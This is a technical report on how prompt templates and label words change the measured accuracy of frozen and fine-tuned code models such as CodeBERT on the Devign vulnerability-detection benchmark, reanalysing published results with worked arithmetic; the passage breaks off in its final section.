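# How prompt templates and label words change the measured performance of frozen code models

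## How a frozen code model is made to answer a question

A language model for code is a neural network that has learned from millions of program functions which words and symbols tend to appear in which contexts. Programmers use such models to search code, document it and complete unfinished lines. Researchers also test whether the models can answer questions about code, such as whether a function contains a security flaw. A tester can first train the model further on labelled examples, or can keep it as it was after its original training (pretraining) and ask the question in words. In the second case the model is *frozen*, meaning that none of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, change for the task. The tester then controls only the wording, but even changing one word in the list of accepted answers has shifted one frozen model's reported accuracy by more than six percentage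 points.

That model is CodeBERT, which Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained, in *CodeBERT*, on functions from GitHub, 2.1 million of them paired with their documentation. The main training task was masked-word prediction. The researchers hid a random 15% of the tokens in each pair (a token is a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) and had the network restore them. For each gap, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the original token by minimising the sum of −log p(original token | everything left visible) over all the gaps. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden tokens are the correct answers. A second task, detecting tokens that had been replaced by plausible substitutes, also used 6.4 million functions without documentation.

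CodeBERT has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. It was trained on code in six languages: Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. The test data below are entirely in C, which is not one of those languages.

A frozen CodeBERT can fill gaps well when the question resembles its training. Feng and colleagues hid the word "max" or "min" in 2,615 pieces of code and had the model choose between the two, with no further training. It chose correctly 85.66% of the time. RoBERTa, a model of the same design trained on ordinary text, managed 62.45%. In one Python example, where the hidden word stood in the documentation and there were four candidates, CodeBERT gave "min" 60.60% and "max" 39.38%: right, though not by much. (For these tests the researchers used a version of CodeBERT trained only on masked words, because its output layer already produces a probability for each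 word.)

It is stranger to ask such a model whether a function is *defective*, because documentation often describes a function as returning a minimum but presumably much less often describes one as bad.

### From a C function to a verdict

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *No More Fine-Tuning?*, brought the gap-filling technique from ordinary language processing to code. They went on to train their models, but the machinery for reading off an answer is the same when the model is frozen. Take this small C function, invented for the purpose:

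```
int read_item(int *table, int i) { return table[i]; }
```

It never checks that `i` lies within the table, so a careless or malicious caller can make it read memory that lies outside.

The tester first wraps the function in a *template*, a fixed piece of text with a slot [X] for the code and a slot [Z] for the answer. With the template "The code [X] is [Z]", the input becomes "The code", the function, "is", and a gap, in that order. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the tester must shorten long functions to leave room for the template.

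The model then runs once and outputs a probability for each word that could fill the gap. Most of that probability may well fall on words unrelated to the question, so the tester needs a *verbalizer*, a rule that maps certain words, called *label words*, to the classes of the task. In the main verbalizer of Wang and colleagues, "bad" and "defective" stand for a defective function, and "clean" and "perfect" stand for a sound one. The template and verbalizer together make up the *prompt*.

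What remains is to turn the probabilities of the label words into one score per class. Write T(x) for the function x wrapped in the template, and W(c) for the set of label words of class c. A common choice is the average:

score(c, x) = (1 / |W(c)|) × Σ p(w | T(x)), summed over the words w in W(c)

The verdict is the class with the larger score. Adding the probabilities instead of averaging them gives the same verdict whenever both classes have the same number of words. Wang and colleagues describe a different rule, which chooses the class of the single most probable label word. All of these rules agree when each class has one word, but they can differ when there are more, as the following invented probabilities show. The second function is a repaired version of the first that checks `i` before reading.

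| Probability at the gap | bad | defective | perfect | clean | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function without the check | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Function with the check | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.017 |

The first set of label words uses "bad" and "defective" for vulnerable, and "perfect" and "clean" for safe. Adding the model's scores for each pair gives the flawed function 0.021 for vulnerable and 0.018 for safe, so it is correctly classified as vulnerable. The repaired function gets 0.017 for vulnerable and 0.019 for safe, so it is correctly classified as safe.

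If the tester replaces "clean" with "good" as the label word for safe code, the flawed function still scores 0.021 for vulnerable, but its score for safe rises to 0.027, so the verdict flips to "safe". The code, the model and the probabilities in the table are unchanged, and the only difference is which column the tester reads.

The repaired function stays "safe" after the swap, with a vulnerable score of 0.017 against a safe score of 0.030, so the prompt now gives the same answer for both functions. The model still rates the flawed function as more suspicious, since the ratio of the vulnerable score to the safe score is 0.78 for the flawed function and 0.57 for the repaired one. "Good" is a more frequent word than "clean" in this position, and adding it pushed both functions towards "safe". A tester who called everything above a ratio of 0.7 vulnerable would get both right again. Changing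 a label word can shift all the answers in one direction, as it did here, or change which functions the model ranks as more suspicious, and a single accuracy figure does not show which of these happened.

(Under the most-probable-word rule the same swap *helps*. Before it, "bad" beats "perfect" for both functions and both count as vulnerable. After it, "good" beats "bad" for the repaired function only. So a report of such an experiment needs to state the scoring rule as well as the words.)

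*Fine-tuning* and *prompt tuning*, as this report uses the terms, both change the model's weights, so the model is no longer frozen. In ordinary fine-tuning, the tester puts a small new classification layer on top of the model, feeds it the model's internal summary of the function, and adjusts the weights on thousands of labelled examples until the layer's output matches the labels. This method uses no gap or label word. In prompt tuning, the examples are wrapped in a template, and the model learns to put the right label word in the gap. Wang and colleagues, whose definition this report follows, reason that this keeps the task in the form the model knows from pretraining. Elsewhere, "prompt tuning" often means training only the prompt, as a string of numbers that need not correspond to any words, while the model itself stays fixed.

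A frozen model gets no such adjustment. If a label word is badly chosen, nothing in the procedure corrects for it.

### The Devign functions

The following sections repeatedly use a test from *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019). Zhou and colleagues gathered changes that developers had made to four large open-source C projects, kept those whose descriptions contained security-related keywords, and had four security researchers spend about 600 hours deciding which changes fixed a vulnerability. They then took each altered function as it was before the change and labeled it 1 (vulnerable) if the change was a fix and 0 (not vulnerable) otherwise. They released the data for two of the projects, QEMU (which imitates one kind of computer on another) and FFmpeg (which handles audio and video).

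Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) added these functions to their benchmark collection, *CodeXGLUE*. The data had no official split, so they shuffled all 27,318 functions and used 21,854 for training, 2,732 for validation (choosing between variants of a method) and 2,732 for the final test. They call the task defect detection. The defects are ones an attacker could use, so "defective" and "vulnerable" mean the same thing here.

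Coimbra, Reis and colleagues (2021), in *On using distributed representations of source code*, counted the classes in each part:

| Split | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Score for always answering "vulnerable" | Score for always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,018 | 11,836 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Validation | 1,187 | 1,545 | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| Test | 1,255 | 1,477 | 45.9% | 54.1% |
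| All | 12,460 | 14,858 | 45.6% | 54.4% |

The last two columns are the *constant-answer baseline*: the accuracy of a program that ignores the code and prints the same word every time. Which class is the larger one matters here, because swapping them would turn a 54% baseline into a 46% one and make a useless prompt look like a modest success. The counts are solid. Guo, Patsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Outside the Comfort Zone*, give the same totals for the full set, and *SAFE* (2024) has the same 1,255 vulnerable functions in the test split. (The 45.0% vulnerable that Wang and colleagues state is slightly off for this version of the data. It fits the smaller set that Zhou and colleagues kept after discarding functions their own method could not process.)

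The validation split has a slightly larger share of safe examples than the test split. A prompt that makes the model label everything safe therefore scores about 2.5 points higher on validation than on test, which can mislead anyone choosing prompts by validation accuracy.

A more serious problem is the accuracy of the labels. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, drew 50 functions labelled vulnerable from the CodeXGLUE version and had three reviewers examine each one, along with the code change that modified it and the developers' discussion. The reviewers confirmed only 24% of the labels. Many of the changes did not fix a security problem, and those that did often also modified harmless functions, which were then labelled vulnerable too.

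If 24% of the vulnerable labels across the test split were correct, and all of the safe labels were, a perfect detector would agree with about 301 of the 1,255 vulnerable labels and all 1,477 safe ones, for an accuracy of 65%. The 24% comes from a sample of only fifty functions, so the detector's true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 60% to 71%. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) lists the benchmark's fine-tuned models at between 62.08% (CodeBERT) and 69.29%. Models trained on these labels therefore score about as well as a perfect detector would, and part of what they have learned is probably the quirks of the labelling. Comparing two prompts on the same functions is still fair, but telling the classes apart on Devign means predicting its labels, and a frozen model has had no chance to learn their quirks.

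### What the scores measure

Most papers on this data report accuracy, but explaining it requires a few more quantities. A model *flags* a function when it classifies the function as vulnerable.

- Accuracy is the share of all functions on which the verdict matches the label.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that the model flags.
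- Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable.
- F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- Discrimination is recall minus the false positive rate.

Discrimination is the most important of these measures. A model that flags 70% of the vulnerable functions and 70% of the safe ones has respectable recall but zero discrimination, because it does not distinguish between them. Perfect verdicts would give 100 points, and a negative value means that the model flags safe functions more often than vulnerable ones.

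Here is how the measures come out on the 2,732 test functions for some imaginary models:

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 54.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags a random tenth | 53.3% | 10% | 10% | 16.4% | 0 |
| Flags a random half | 50.0% | 50% | 50% | 47.9% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 45.9% | 100% | 100% | 63.0% | 0 |
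| Flags 1,130 vulnerable and 1,130 safe functions | 54.1% | 90.0% | 76.5% | 64.3% | 13.5 |

The first and last rows have the same accuracy, but one of these models ignores the code, while the other has picked up a weak but real signal.

A line of algebra shows why. On this test split, with all quantities written as fractions,

accuracy = 0.541 + 0.459 × discrimination − 0.081 × false positive rate

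If the model cannot tell the two classes apart, its accuracy depends only on how often it flags a function, falling from 54.1% if it never does to 45.9% if it always does. A prompt can therefore change accuracy by up to 8.1 points just by changing how often the model flags. The swing of more than six points mentioned at the start is smaller than this, so its size alone cannot show that the new label word improved the model's judgement. Chance also affects the score: for a model that guesses at random, accuracy on 2,732 functions varies by almost two points either way.

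Wang and colleagues report 53.99% accuracy for CodeBERT with a prompt and no training. That is 1,475 correct predictions on the test split, two fewer than the 1,477 from predicting "safe" every time. CodeBERT may have predicted "safe" for nearly every input, or it may have behaved more like the model in the last row of the table. Accuracy, the only measure they used for this task, cannot distinguish the two.

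In practice, some models give the same answer for every function. Guo and colleagues ran CodeBERT on all 27,318 Devign functions without a prompt, using an untrained classification layer, and it flagged every function as vulnerable. Another model in their study, fine-tuned on a different collection of vulnerable code, flagged none. Both have a discrimination of zero. A third model, a CodeBERT fine-tuned on their own C dataset, flagged 63.08% of the vulnerable functions and 57.35% of the safe ones, a discrimination of 5.7 points. It is the only one of the three that separates vulnerable functions from safe ones, though weakly, yet it can score lower than the other two on the usual metrics. Its F1 is 54.51%, against 62.65% for the model that flags everything, and its accuracy works out at 52.0%, against 54.4% for the model that flags nothing.

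F1 does not fix the problem with accuracy, because it rewards a leaning towards "vulnerable", while accuracy on Devign rewards a leaning towards "safe". Ding and colleagues reject both measures because nearly all code in real software is harmless, so a usable tool must above all avoid false alarms, and neither measure shows whether it does. They propose measuring how many vulnerabilities a detector misses once it has been tuned to flag no more than, for example, 0.5% of safe functions. Their measure is better than discrimination for deciding whether to buy a tool, because discrimination gives a point of recall and a point of false positive rate equal weight. Discrimination is easier to use for comparing prompts, because anyone can calculate it from a published recall and false positive rate.

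Discrimination measures only the verdicts at one cut-off, so it can miss information in the underlying scores. In the worked example, after "good" replaced "clean", the model labelled both functions "safe" and discrimination was zero, yet the flawed function still received the more suspicious score. Checking for this remaining information requires a measure such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (50% is chance).

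*VulValidate* (2026) shows how much these measures can differ. It tested trained detectors on a dataset where 97.04% of the functions are not vulnerable. The best detector, a fine-tuned version of the code model CodeT5, reached an accuracy of 96.25%, slightly worse than always answering "safe". It flagged 39.66% of the vulnerable functions and, as calculated from its precision, about 1.5% of the safe ones, a discrimination of 38 points. Its AUROC was 91%. Computing AUROC for a frozen model requires its probabilities at the gap for each function, not just its verdicts.

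## CodeBERT trained with different prompts, 2022

*Genetic Auto-prompt Learning for Pre-trained Code Intelligence Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the one-word change that shifted a frozen CodeBERT's score by 6.66 points. Its prompts came from Wang and colleagues, who had used them in 2022 on a CodeBERT that was not frozen and had seen much smaller differences.

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether prompt tuning beats ordinary fine-tuning. For each prompt, they trained a fresh copy of CodeBERT on the whole Devign training split for five passes in batches of 64 functions (about 1,700 weight updates). They then scored it on the test split with the same prompt.

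The first comparison varied the template and kept the label words fixed ("bad" and "defective" for one label, "clean" and "perfect" for the other). It also included a version of each template with the words replaced by *virtual tokens*, which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word and are adjusted during training along with the model's weights.

| Template | Accuracy with words | Accuracy with virtual tokens |
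|---|---|---|
| The code [X] is [Z] | 64.17% | 63.34% |
| [X] It is [Z] | 63.92% | 63.39% |
| [X] The code is [Z] | 63.68% | 63.15% |
| A [Z] code [X] | 63.36% | 62.95% |

The second comparison kept the best template and varied the verbalizer.

| Words for defective | Words for sound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| bad, defective | clean, perfect | 64.17% |
| bad | perfect | 63.71% |
| first row, plus "insecure" | first row, plus "secure" | 63.26% |
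| those three, plus "vulnerable" | those three, plus "invulnerable" | 63.10% |
| Yes | No | 63.08% |

Fine-tuning without a prompt scored 62.12%. Two label words per class did best, and Wang and colleagues suggest that adding more may bias the predictions. They attribute the low score of "Yes" and "No" to grammar, since people don't write "The code … is yes". Overall, they find that prompt templates have a "large impact" on performance.

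The differences look larger in the paper's text than in its tables because most of the percentages in the text are relative. The "3.30%" improvement over fine-tuning is a gain of 2.05 points on a score of 62.12. Moving "The code" after the function lowers the score by "0.8%", or 0.49 points, and using "Yes" and "No" instead of "bad" and "perfect" lowers it by "0.99%", or 0.63 points. The "1.39%" advantage of the best template over "A [Z] code [X]" doesn't match the tables, where the difference is 0.81 points, or 1.28% in relative terms.

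### How much of the spread is chance

A test set is a sample. Another 2,732 functions from the same projects would have given a somewhat different score, even with the same model and prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the size of this effect, the standard error. For an accuracy p on n functions it is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.64 × 0.36 / 2,732) ≈ 0.92 points

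The score would fall within about 1.8 points of its long-run value 95% of the time. The difference between two scores from separate samples would have a standard error of √(0.92² + 0.92²) ≈ 1.3 points.

That is too pessimistic here, because every prompt was tested on the same functions. If the sample contains many easy ones, all the scores rise together and the gaps between them stay the same. Miller therefore recommends a *paired* comparison, which uses the difference between two models' scores on each function. With two classes, that difference is zero wherever the models predict the same class, so only the disagreements contribute. For two models with similar scores, the standard error is close to √(d / n), where d is the share of functions on which they disagree.

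Wang and colleagues do not give d in their tables, but an experiment by Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, allows an estimate. They trained CodeBERT on Devign three times without a prompt, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance choices made during training. The three runs gave the same verdict on 69% of the test functions. On the other 31%, they must have split two against one, so two of the three possible pairs disagreed. Any two runs therefore disagreed on an average of about 21% of functions, which gives a paired standard error of 0.87 points. A gap between two prompts would have to exceed about 1.7 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

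The scores of the eight prompts made of words differ by at most 1.09 points, or about 30 functions. With this much noise, eight equally good prompts would typically spread over about 1.75 points. These results therefore don't support the claimed "large impact" for the trained CodeBERT, or the advice to use two label words per class, which is based on a lead of 13 functions over one word per class.

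The estimate of d comes from Steenhoek's models and could be too high here. If Wang and colleagues used one seed throughout, their models may have agreed more often. A score such as 63.71% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of functions out of 2,732, so some of the figures may be averages over several runs, which would reduce the noise too. Even so, the 1.09-point difference would count as more than chance only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 8.5% of the functions.

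Wording may still have a small effect. Real words outscored virtual tokens in all four templates, by 0.41 to 0.83 points, although four results in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The researchers would have needed to train each prompt several times and average the scores to detect effects this small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports, for example, that pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduces an error of about 4 points to 1 or 2 on a set of 164 programming problems.

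Wording mattered even less on tasks where the model writes text. Wang and colleagues had CodeT5, a code model with versions of 60 and 220 million parameters, write comments for functions. Replacing "Summarize" with "Generate comments for" in the prompt raised the smaller version's score from 18.41 to 18.42 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference text, and left the larger version's score at 19.25.

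### Whether a prompt beats no prompt

The gain of 2.05 points over fine-tuning is larger than any gap between prompts, and Wang and colleagues report that it is statistically significant (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). It also exceeds the 1.7-point difference that the choice of test functions would usually produce. The journal version, *Prompt Tuning in Code Intelligence* (2023), adds a fourth task and reaches the same conclusion.

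But 64.17% is the result for the best prompt they tried, and they compared it with a single fine-tuning figure. The eight prompts made of words averaged 63.5%, only 1.4 points above fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure may also be low. Steenhoek and colleagues averaged 64% over three runs of CodeBERT without any prompt, so the whole gain could come from how well the baseline happened to be trained.

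The fuller results in the repository of *No More Fine-Tuning?* give another reason for doubt. With the worded template "Defect [X] [Z]", the two sizes of CodeT5 scored 63.00% and 64.98%, practically the same as the 62.96% and 65.00% they scored when fine-tuned without a prompt. The paper reports gains for CodeT5, to 63.91% and 65.82%, but these came from putting 200 virtual tokens in front of the function, not from the meaning of a sentence. That was the best of the five lengths tested.

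### Why training shrinks the effect

The repository also lists a verbalizer that the paper leaves out, which replaces "clean" with "indefective". The trained model scored 64.28% with it and 64.17% with the original, a difference of three functions. The same swap moved frozen CodeBERT's score by 6.66 points.

This happens because training removes the preference that pretraining gave one label word over the other. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which rescales the model's probabilities for the label words to sum to one and uses −log of the correct word's share as the loss. Suppose the pretrained model favours "perfect" over "bad" after almost any code. The loss is then high on most of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in the training set, and training on each of them raises the probability of "bad" and lowers that of "perfect".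 The sound functions have the opposite effect. The two effects balance only when the model's average probability for "bad" matches the share of vulnerable functions, 45.8%.

Training can replace the meaning of the label words in the same way, by tying any two distinct outputs to the features of the code that predict the labels. Le Scao and Rush tested this on ordinary language tasks by replacing label words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, using a version of RoBERTa with 355 million parameters. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and has 392,702 training examples, a prompt with sensible words was worth about 3,500 extra training examples compared with a plain classification layer. A prompt with first names was worth about 3,350, a difference well within the error. On a similar task with only 250 examples, sensible words were worth 90 examples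 and first names 12. Sensible words help when data is scarce because the model needs examples to learn which name means yes and which means no.

Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, also removed the template, leaving the input, a gap and random label words. They trained on 16 examples per class, and this prompt still clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on three of eight tasks with RoBERTa and on five with ALBERT. They conclude that the choice of prompt is extremely important only for models that receive no such training. With so few examples, however, wording could still affect results. On one set of yes-or-no questions, ALBERT's score fell from 73.5% to 53.7% when they removed the template and kept the label words.

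These experiments tested each model with the wording it was trained on. A CodeBERT trained to answer "bad" might not perform as well with a new template or a new pair of label words. *PAFT* (2025) reports that the performance of LLaMA3-8B, a much larger language model, still varied considerably between prompts after fine-tuning. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models of three sizes to judge search results with one fixed instruction, then tested them on paraphrases of it. Training reduced the variation between paraphrases by 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no reliable change, and its results depended on which instruction was used in training.

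*On the Effectiveness of Instruction-Tuning Local LLMs for Identifying Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) contains an apparent exception even when the wording stays the same. Park, Ko and Cho trained CodeT5 to name the type of vulnerability in a function, with ten possible answers. Four styles of prompt scored between 73.16% and 77.50% on 5,000 test functions. With a standard error of 0.6 points per score, the choice of test functions cannot explain that range, but the training run might. The 77.50% matches their result for a single seed, while the average over five seeds, each with its own split of the data, was 81.71%. Changing the seed can therefore matter about as much as changing the prompt did.

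### The score without training

Wang and colleagues also measured what happens with little training data or none. They drew small balanced sets from the training functions, five for each size, trained four times on each, and averaged the results for CodeBERT:

| Training functions per class | With a prompt | Without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.99% | 50.52% |
| 16 | 52.98% | 52.15% |
| 32 | 53.83% | 53.01% |
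| 64 | 54.28% | 53.61% |
| 128 | 56.19% | 55.28% |

The first row gives the score of a frozen model. Wang and colleagues point out that this score, 53.99%, is higher than the scores after prompt tuning on 32 functions per class or fine-tuning on 64. They infer that a prompt can draw out a pretrained model's knowledge without changing its weights.

The comparison with 50.52% is weak support for this. Without a prompt, the verdict comes from an untrained classification layer with random weights, so a score near 50% is expected. Flagging nothing would score about 54.1%, slightly more than the 53.99% achieved with the prompt. A score of 53.99% is as consistent with a model that cannot discriminate as with one that can a little, so it is no evidence that the prompt drew out any ability to discriminate.

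Accuracy could drop after a little training even if the model became better at distinguishing defective functions from safe ones. A balanced training set teaches the model to predict defects in half of all functions, which lowers its accuracy on this test set. If the model trained on 16 functions per class flagged half of the safe test functions, its 52.98% accuracy would correspond to a discrimination of about 6.5 points. Under the same assumption, the 53.83% accuracy after training on 32 per class would correspond to about 8 points. The frozen model could have reached its higher accuracy with a discrimination of zero.

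## Frozen CodeBERT with five hand-written prompts, 2024

Chengzhe Feng and colleagues (2024) were planning a program that designs prompts automatically, and first wanted to know how much a frozen code model's score depends on the prompt. They tested a frozen CodeBERT with the prompts that Wang and colleagues had used in training. (A different Feng led the team that built CodeBERT in 2020.)

The study compared five prompts with a no-prompt baseline on the 2,732 functions of the Devign test split, measuring only accuracy. As before, [X] is the slot for the function and [Z] is the gap the model fills.

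| Template | Words for safe | Words for vulnerable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The [X] code is [Z] | indefective, perfect | bad, defective | 54.10% |
| The [X] code is [Z] | no | yes | 53.40% |
| The [X] code is [Z] | clean, perfect | bad, defective | 47.44% |
| [X] It is [Z] | clean, perfect | bad, defective | 47.95% |
| [X] The code is [Z] | clean, perfect | bad, defective | 45.86% |
| No prompt | none | none | 45.86% |

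The first and third rows differ in one word. The model gets 1,478 functions right with "indefective" and 1,296 with "clean", a difference of 182 functions, or 6.66 percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' trained model, the same swap changed the number of correct answers by three.

The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test functions. Even if the two prompts led to different predictions on four out of five functions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. Variation between training runs can't explain the gap either, because the model is frozen. The word therefore did change the score, but it is still unclear what the score was measuring.

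Feng and colleagues conclude that the design of the verbalizer seems to matter more than that of the template. Scores varied by 6.66 points across three verbalizers in the same template, but by only 2.09 points across three templates with the same verbalizer. However, they tested only five of the nine possible combinations, and they compared the templates using only "clean" and "perfect", the lowest-scoring verbalizer. If those words strongly bias the model towards one answer, no template may be able to correct for it, and the choice of template will look unimportant. With a more evenly balanced pair of words, it might have mattered a lot.

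The "yes" and "no" row is odd if the score depends on the prompt's meaning. Wang and colleagues attributed this pair's low score in their trained model to grammar. "The code is no" is just as ungrammatical with a frozen model, yet here the pair scores almost six points higher than the grammatical "clean" and "perfect".

### Comments and translations

The same paper has two further experiments in which the model generates text, so it needs no verbalizer. Both use the 220-million-parameter version of CodeT5. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it first because it did too poorly without training to be worth testing. These results therefore show how a prompt affects a model that has already learned the task or a closely related one.

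For code summarization, they fine-tuned CodeT5 to write comments for Python functions and then had it write comments for Java functions:

| Prompt | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Code [X] Summarization [Z] | 17.39 |
| [X] Summarization [Z] | 17.34 |
| No prompt | 17.29 |
| Generate comments for java [X] [Z] | 17.18 |
| Generate comments for [X] [Z] | 17.17 |
| Summarize [X] [Z] | 17.06 |
| Generate summarization for [X] [Z] | 16.70 |

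Changing "comments" to "summarization" in the fifth prompt lowers the score by 0.47 points. But four of the six prompts score lower than using no prompt, and the best scores 0.10 points higher.

For translation, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5 to turn C# into Java and added a prompt only afterwards. Five prompts scored between 77.15 and 79.82 BLEU on 1,000 test programs, compared with 79.50 without a prompt. They point out that the best prompt, "Translate [X] into java [Z]", also beat the CodeT5 that Wang and colleagues had trained with prompts, by only 0.06 points.

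They also scored the translations with CodeBLEU, which gives a quarter of the weight to ordinary BLEU and the rest to a weighted BLEU, matching syntax and matching data flow. The model scored 85.08 without a prompt and between 84.09 and 85.03 with each of the prompts. Whether a prompt helps a fine-tuned translator therefore depends on which of the two similar measures is used.

The paper summarizes the results on the three tasks as "performance variations" of 8.24%, 3.99% and 3.36% compared to the baseline, but these figures are not on the same scale. The first, for defect prediction, is the gap in percentage points between the lowest and highest accuracy. The other two are the gap between the lowest and highest BLEU, divided by the score without a prompt (0.69 / 17.29 and 2.67 / 79.50). In points, the three gaps are 8.24, 0.69 and 2.67. In relative terms, they are 18.0%, 3.99% and 3.36%.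 On either scale, defect prediction stands out much more than the paper's summary suggests.

### Two scores that add up to 100%

The score 45.86% appears twice in the defect table, once with a prompt and once without. Elsewhere in the paper, CodeBERT with a template of trained virtual tokens scores 54.14%, and so does CodeT5+ (a newer code model with 770 million parameters) with a hand-written prompt.

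The accuracies of 45.86% (1,253 functions) and 54.14% (1,479 functions) add up to exactly 100% of the 2,732 functions. Two programs that always gave opposite answers would produce this result, because exactly one of them would be right about each function.

The paper's scores are close to what the published labels imply, but they don't match exactly. Coimbra and colleagues counted 1,255 vulnerable and 1,477 safe functions in the test split, so always answering "vulnerable" should score 45.94% and always answering "safe" should score 54.06%. Both of the paper's scores are off by two functions, in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues may have used a copy of the data in which two labels differed. The models may instead have made a few exceptions to their constant answer, although it would then be strange for four set-ups to end up with the same totals. The paper gives no class counts, so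 this small discrepancy remains unexplained.

The best hand-written prompt gets 1,478 functions right on either set of labels, while answering "safe" every time gets 1,477 or 1,479, depending on the set. The best and worst results in the table differ by 225 functions, and the two constant answers differ by 222 on the published labels.

Accuracy does not determine discrimination (recall minus the false positive rate), but it limits it. If a model flags TP of the 1,255 vulnerable functions and passes TN of the 1,477 safe ones, then

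correct answers = TP + TN

discrimination = TP / 1,255 + TN / 1,477 − 1

For a given number of correct answers, discrimination is highest when as many of them as possible are for vulnerable functions, and lowest when as many as possible are for safe ones. The last column below follows from this. The third column shows the share of functions a model with no discrimination would have to flag to reach the same score.

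| Prompt | Correct | Share flagged if discrimination is zero | Possible discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| indefective, perfect | 1,478 | about 0% | 0.1 to 15.1 |
| no / yes | 1,459 | 8% | −1.2 to 13.8 |
| clean, perfect, with "It is" | 1,310 | 75% | −11.3 to 3.7 |
| clean, perfect | 1,296 | 82% | −12.3 to 2.8 |
| clean, perfect, with "The code is" at the end | 1,253 | about 100% | −15.2 to −0.2 |
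| No prompt | 1,253 | about 100% | −15.2 to −0.2 |

Judging by these numbers, the label word may have mostly determined which single answer CodeBERT gave to nearly every function, a possibility Feng and colleagues do not consider. CodeBERT would have called almost every function safe with "indefective" and most of them vulnerable with "clean" (at least 82%, if it told the two classes apart no worse than chance). The 6.66 points would then come from Devign having more safe functions than vulnerable ones.

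This is an inference, and the top row of the table leaves room for another story. The following two models both get 1,478 functions right:

| | Vulnerable, flagged | Vulnerable, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 1 | 1,254 | 0 | 1,477 | 0.1 |
| Cautious but informed | 1,255 | 0 | 1,254 | 223 | 15.1 |

The second would be a somewhat useful detector, because it catches every vulnerable function and correctly identifies 223 safe ones. If "indefective" had produced that model, the new word would have improved the model's ability to tell the two classes apart, because no model with the "clean" score can have a discrimination above 2.8. The constant answer is much more likely, given how exactly the recurring scores complement each other and how weakly even trained models separate these classes. Settling the question requires a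 confusion matrix, which is the four counts in a row of this table. Anyone who reruns the experiment can easily print one, since the program already has to compare each prediction with its label.

If the reading is right, the size of the "prompt effect" depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the test set. A gain from real insight into code would not vary in this way. On the Devign validation split, switching from one constant answer to the other would change accuracy by 13.1 points instead of 8.1. On a set with equal classes, it would make no difference. On Choi2017, which Guo and colleagues also used, 7,054 of 14,000 functions are vulnerable, so the "better" word would score slightly lower.

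*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), a study of how far one can trust the confidence of code models, swaps the two class totals for Devign. A reader who relied on those totals would also mix up the two constant answers, which give every example the same label.

### The baseline without a prompt

Feng and colleagues report that their best prompt improved on "direct inference" with CodeBERT by 8.24%. In direct inference, they passed each function to a classification layer on top of the model, without fine-tuning. What the improvement means depends on where that layer got its weights.

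CodeBERT's pretraining used no class labels, so it produced no classifier. The Hugging Face forum post *Finetuning a specific task when pretrained model isn't trained on that specific* shows what happens when a user loads the standard CodeBERT file into a classification model with the company's software, which most researchers use to load such models. The software warns that it has "newly initialized" the classifier's weights and that the user should probably train them. This means the weights are random numbers, about 592,000 of them for two classes.

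Feng and colleagues do not describe how they set up their layer, but they used the same company's software and mention no training, so the baseline was almost certainly a random projection of CodeBERT's internal summary of each function. Such a projection can give every function the same label instead of splitting them evenly. If the summaries of different C functions are very similar, the same random weights give them all nearly the same score, so they all fall on the same side of the decision threshold, and the random seed determines which side.

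This would explain why the untuned CodeBERT of Guo and colleagues flagged everything, not only in Devign but in all six of their datasets, some 89,000 functions in all. They also put untrained classification layers on larger models, and on Devign these had different leanings but no useful discrimination:

| Untuned model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
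| CodeBERT | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mistral-7b | 99.4% | 99.5% | −0.2 |
| CodeLlama-13b | 93.0% | 94.3% | −1.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 43.1% | 49.6% | −6.5 |

Mixtral, with 46.7 billion parameters, did worst. Size is no help when the last step is a random one.

With another seed, Feng's baseline could plausibly have scored 54% instead of 46%, and the best prompt would then have shown no improvement. The 50.52% that Wang and colleagues got without a prompt or training would fit an average over seeds, some scoring near 46% and others near 54%. The 8.24-point gain is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that prompt learning "can unlock the potential" of pretrained models. A fairer baseline is the better of the two constant answers, and no prompt in the table classifies more than one additional function correctly.

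### How one word can tip nearly every answer

The model's verdict depends on which class scores higher, so it is enough to look at the ratio of the two scores. Its logarithm splits into two parts:

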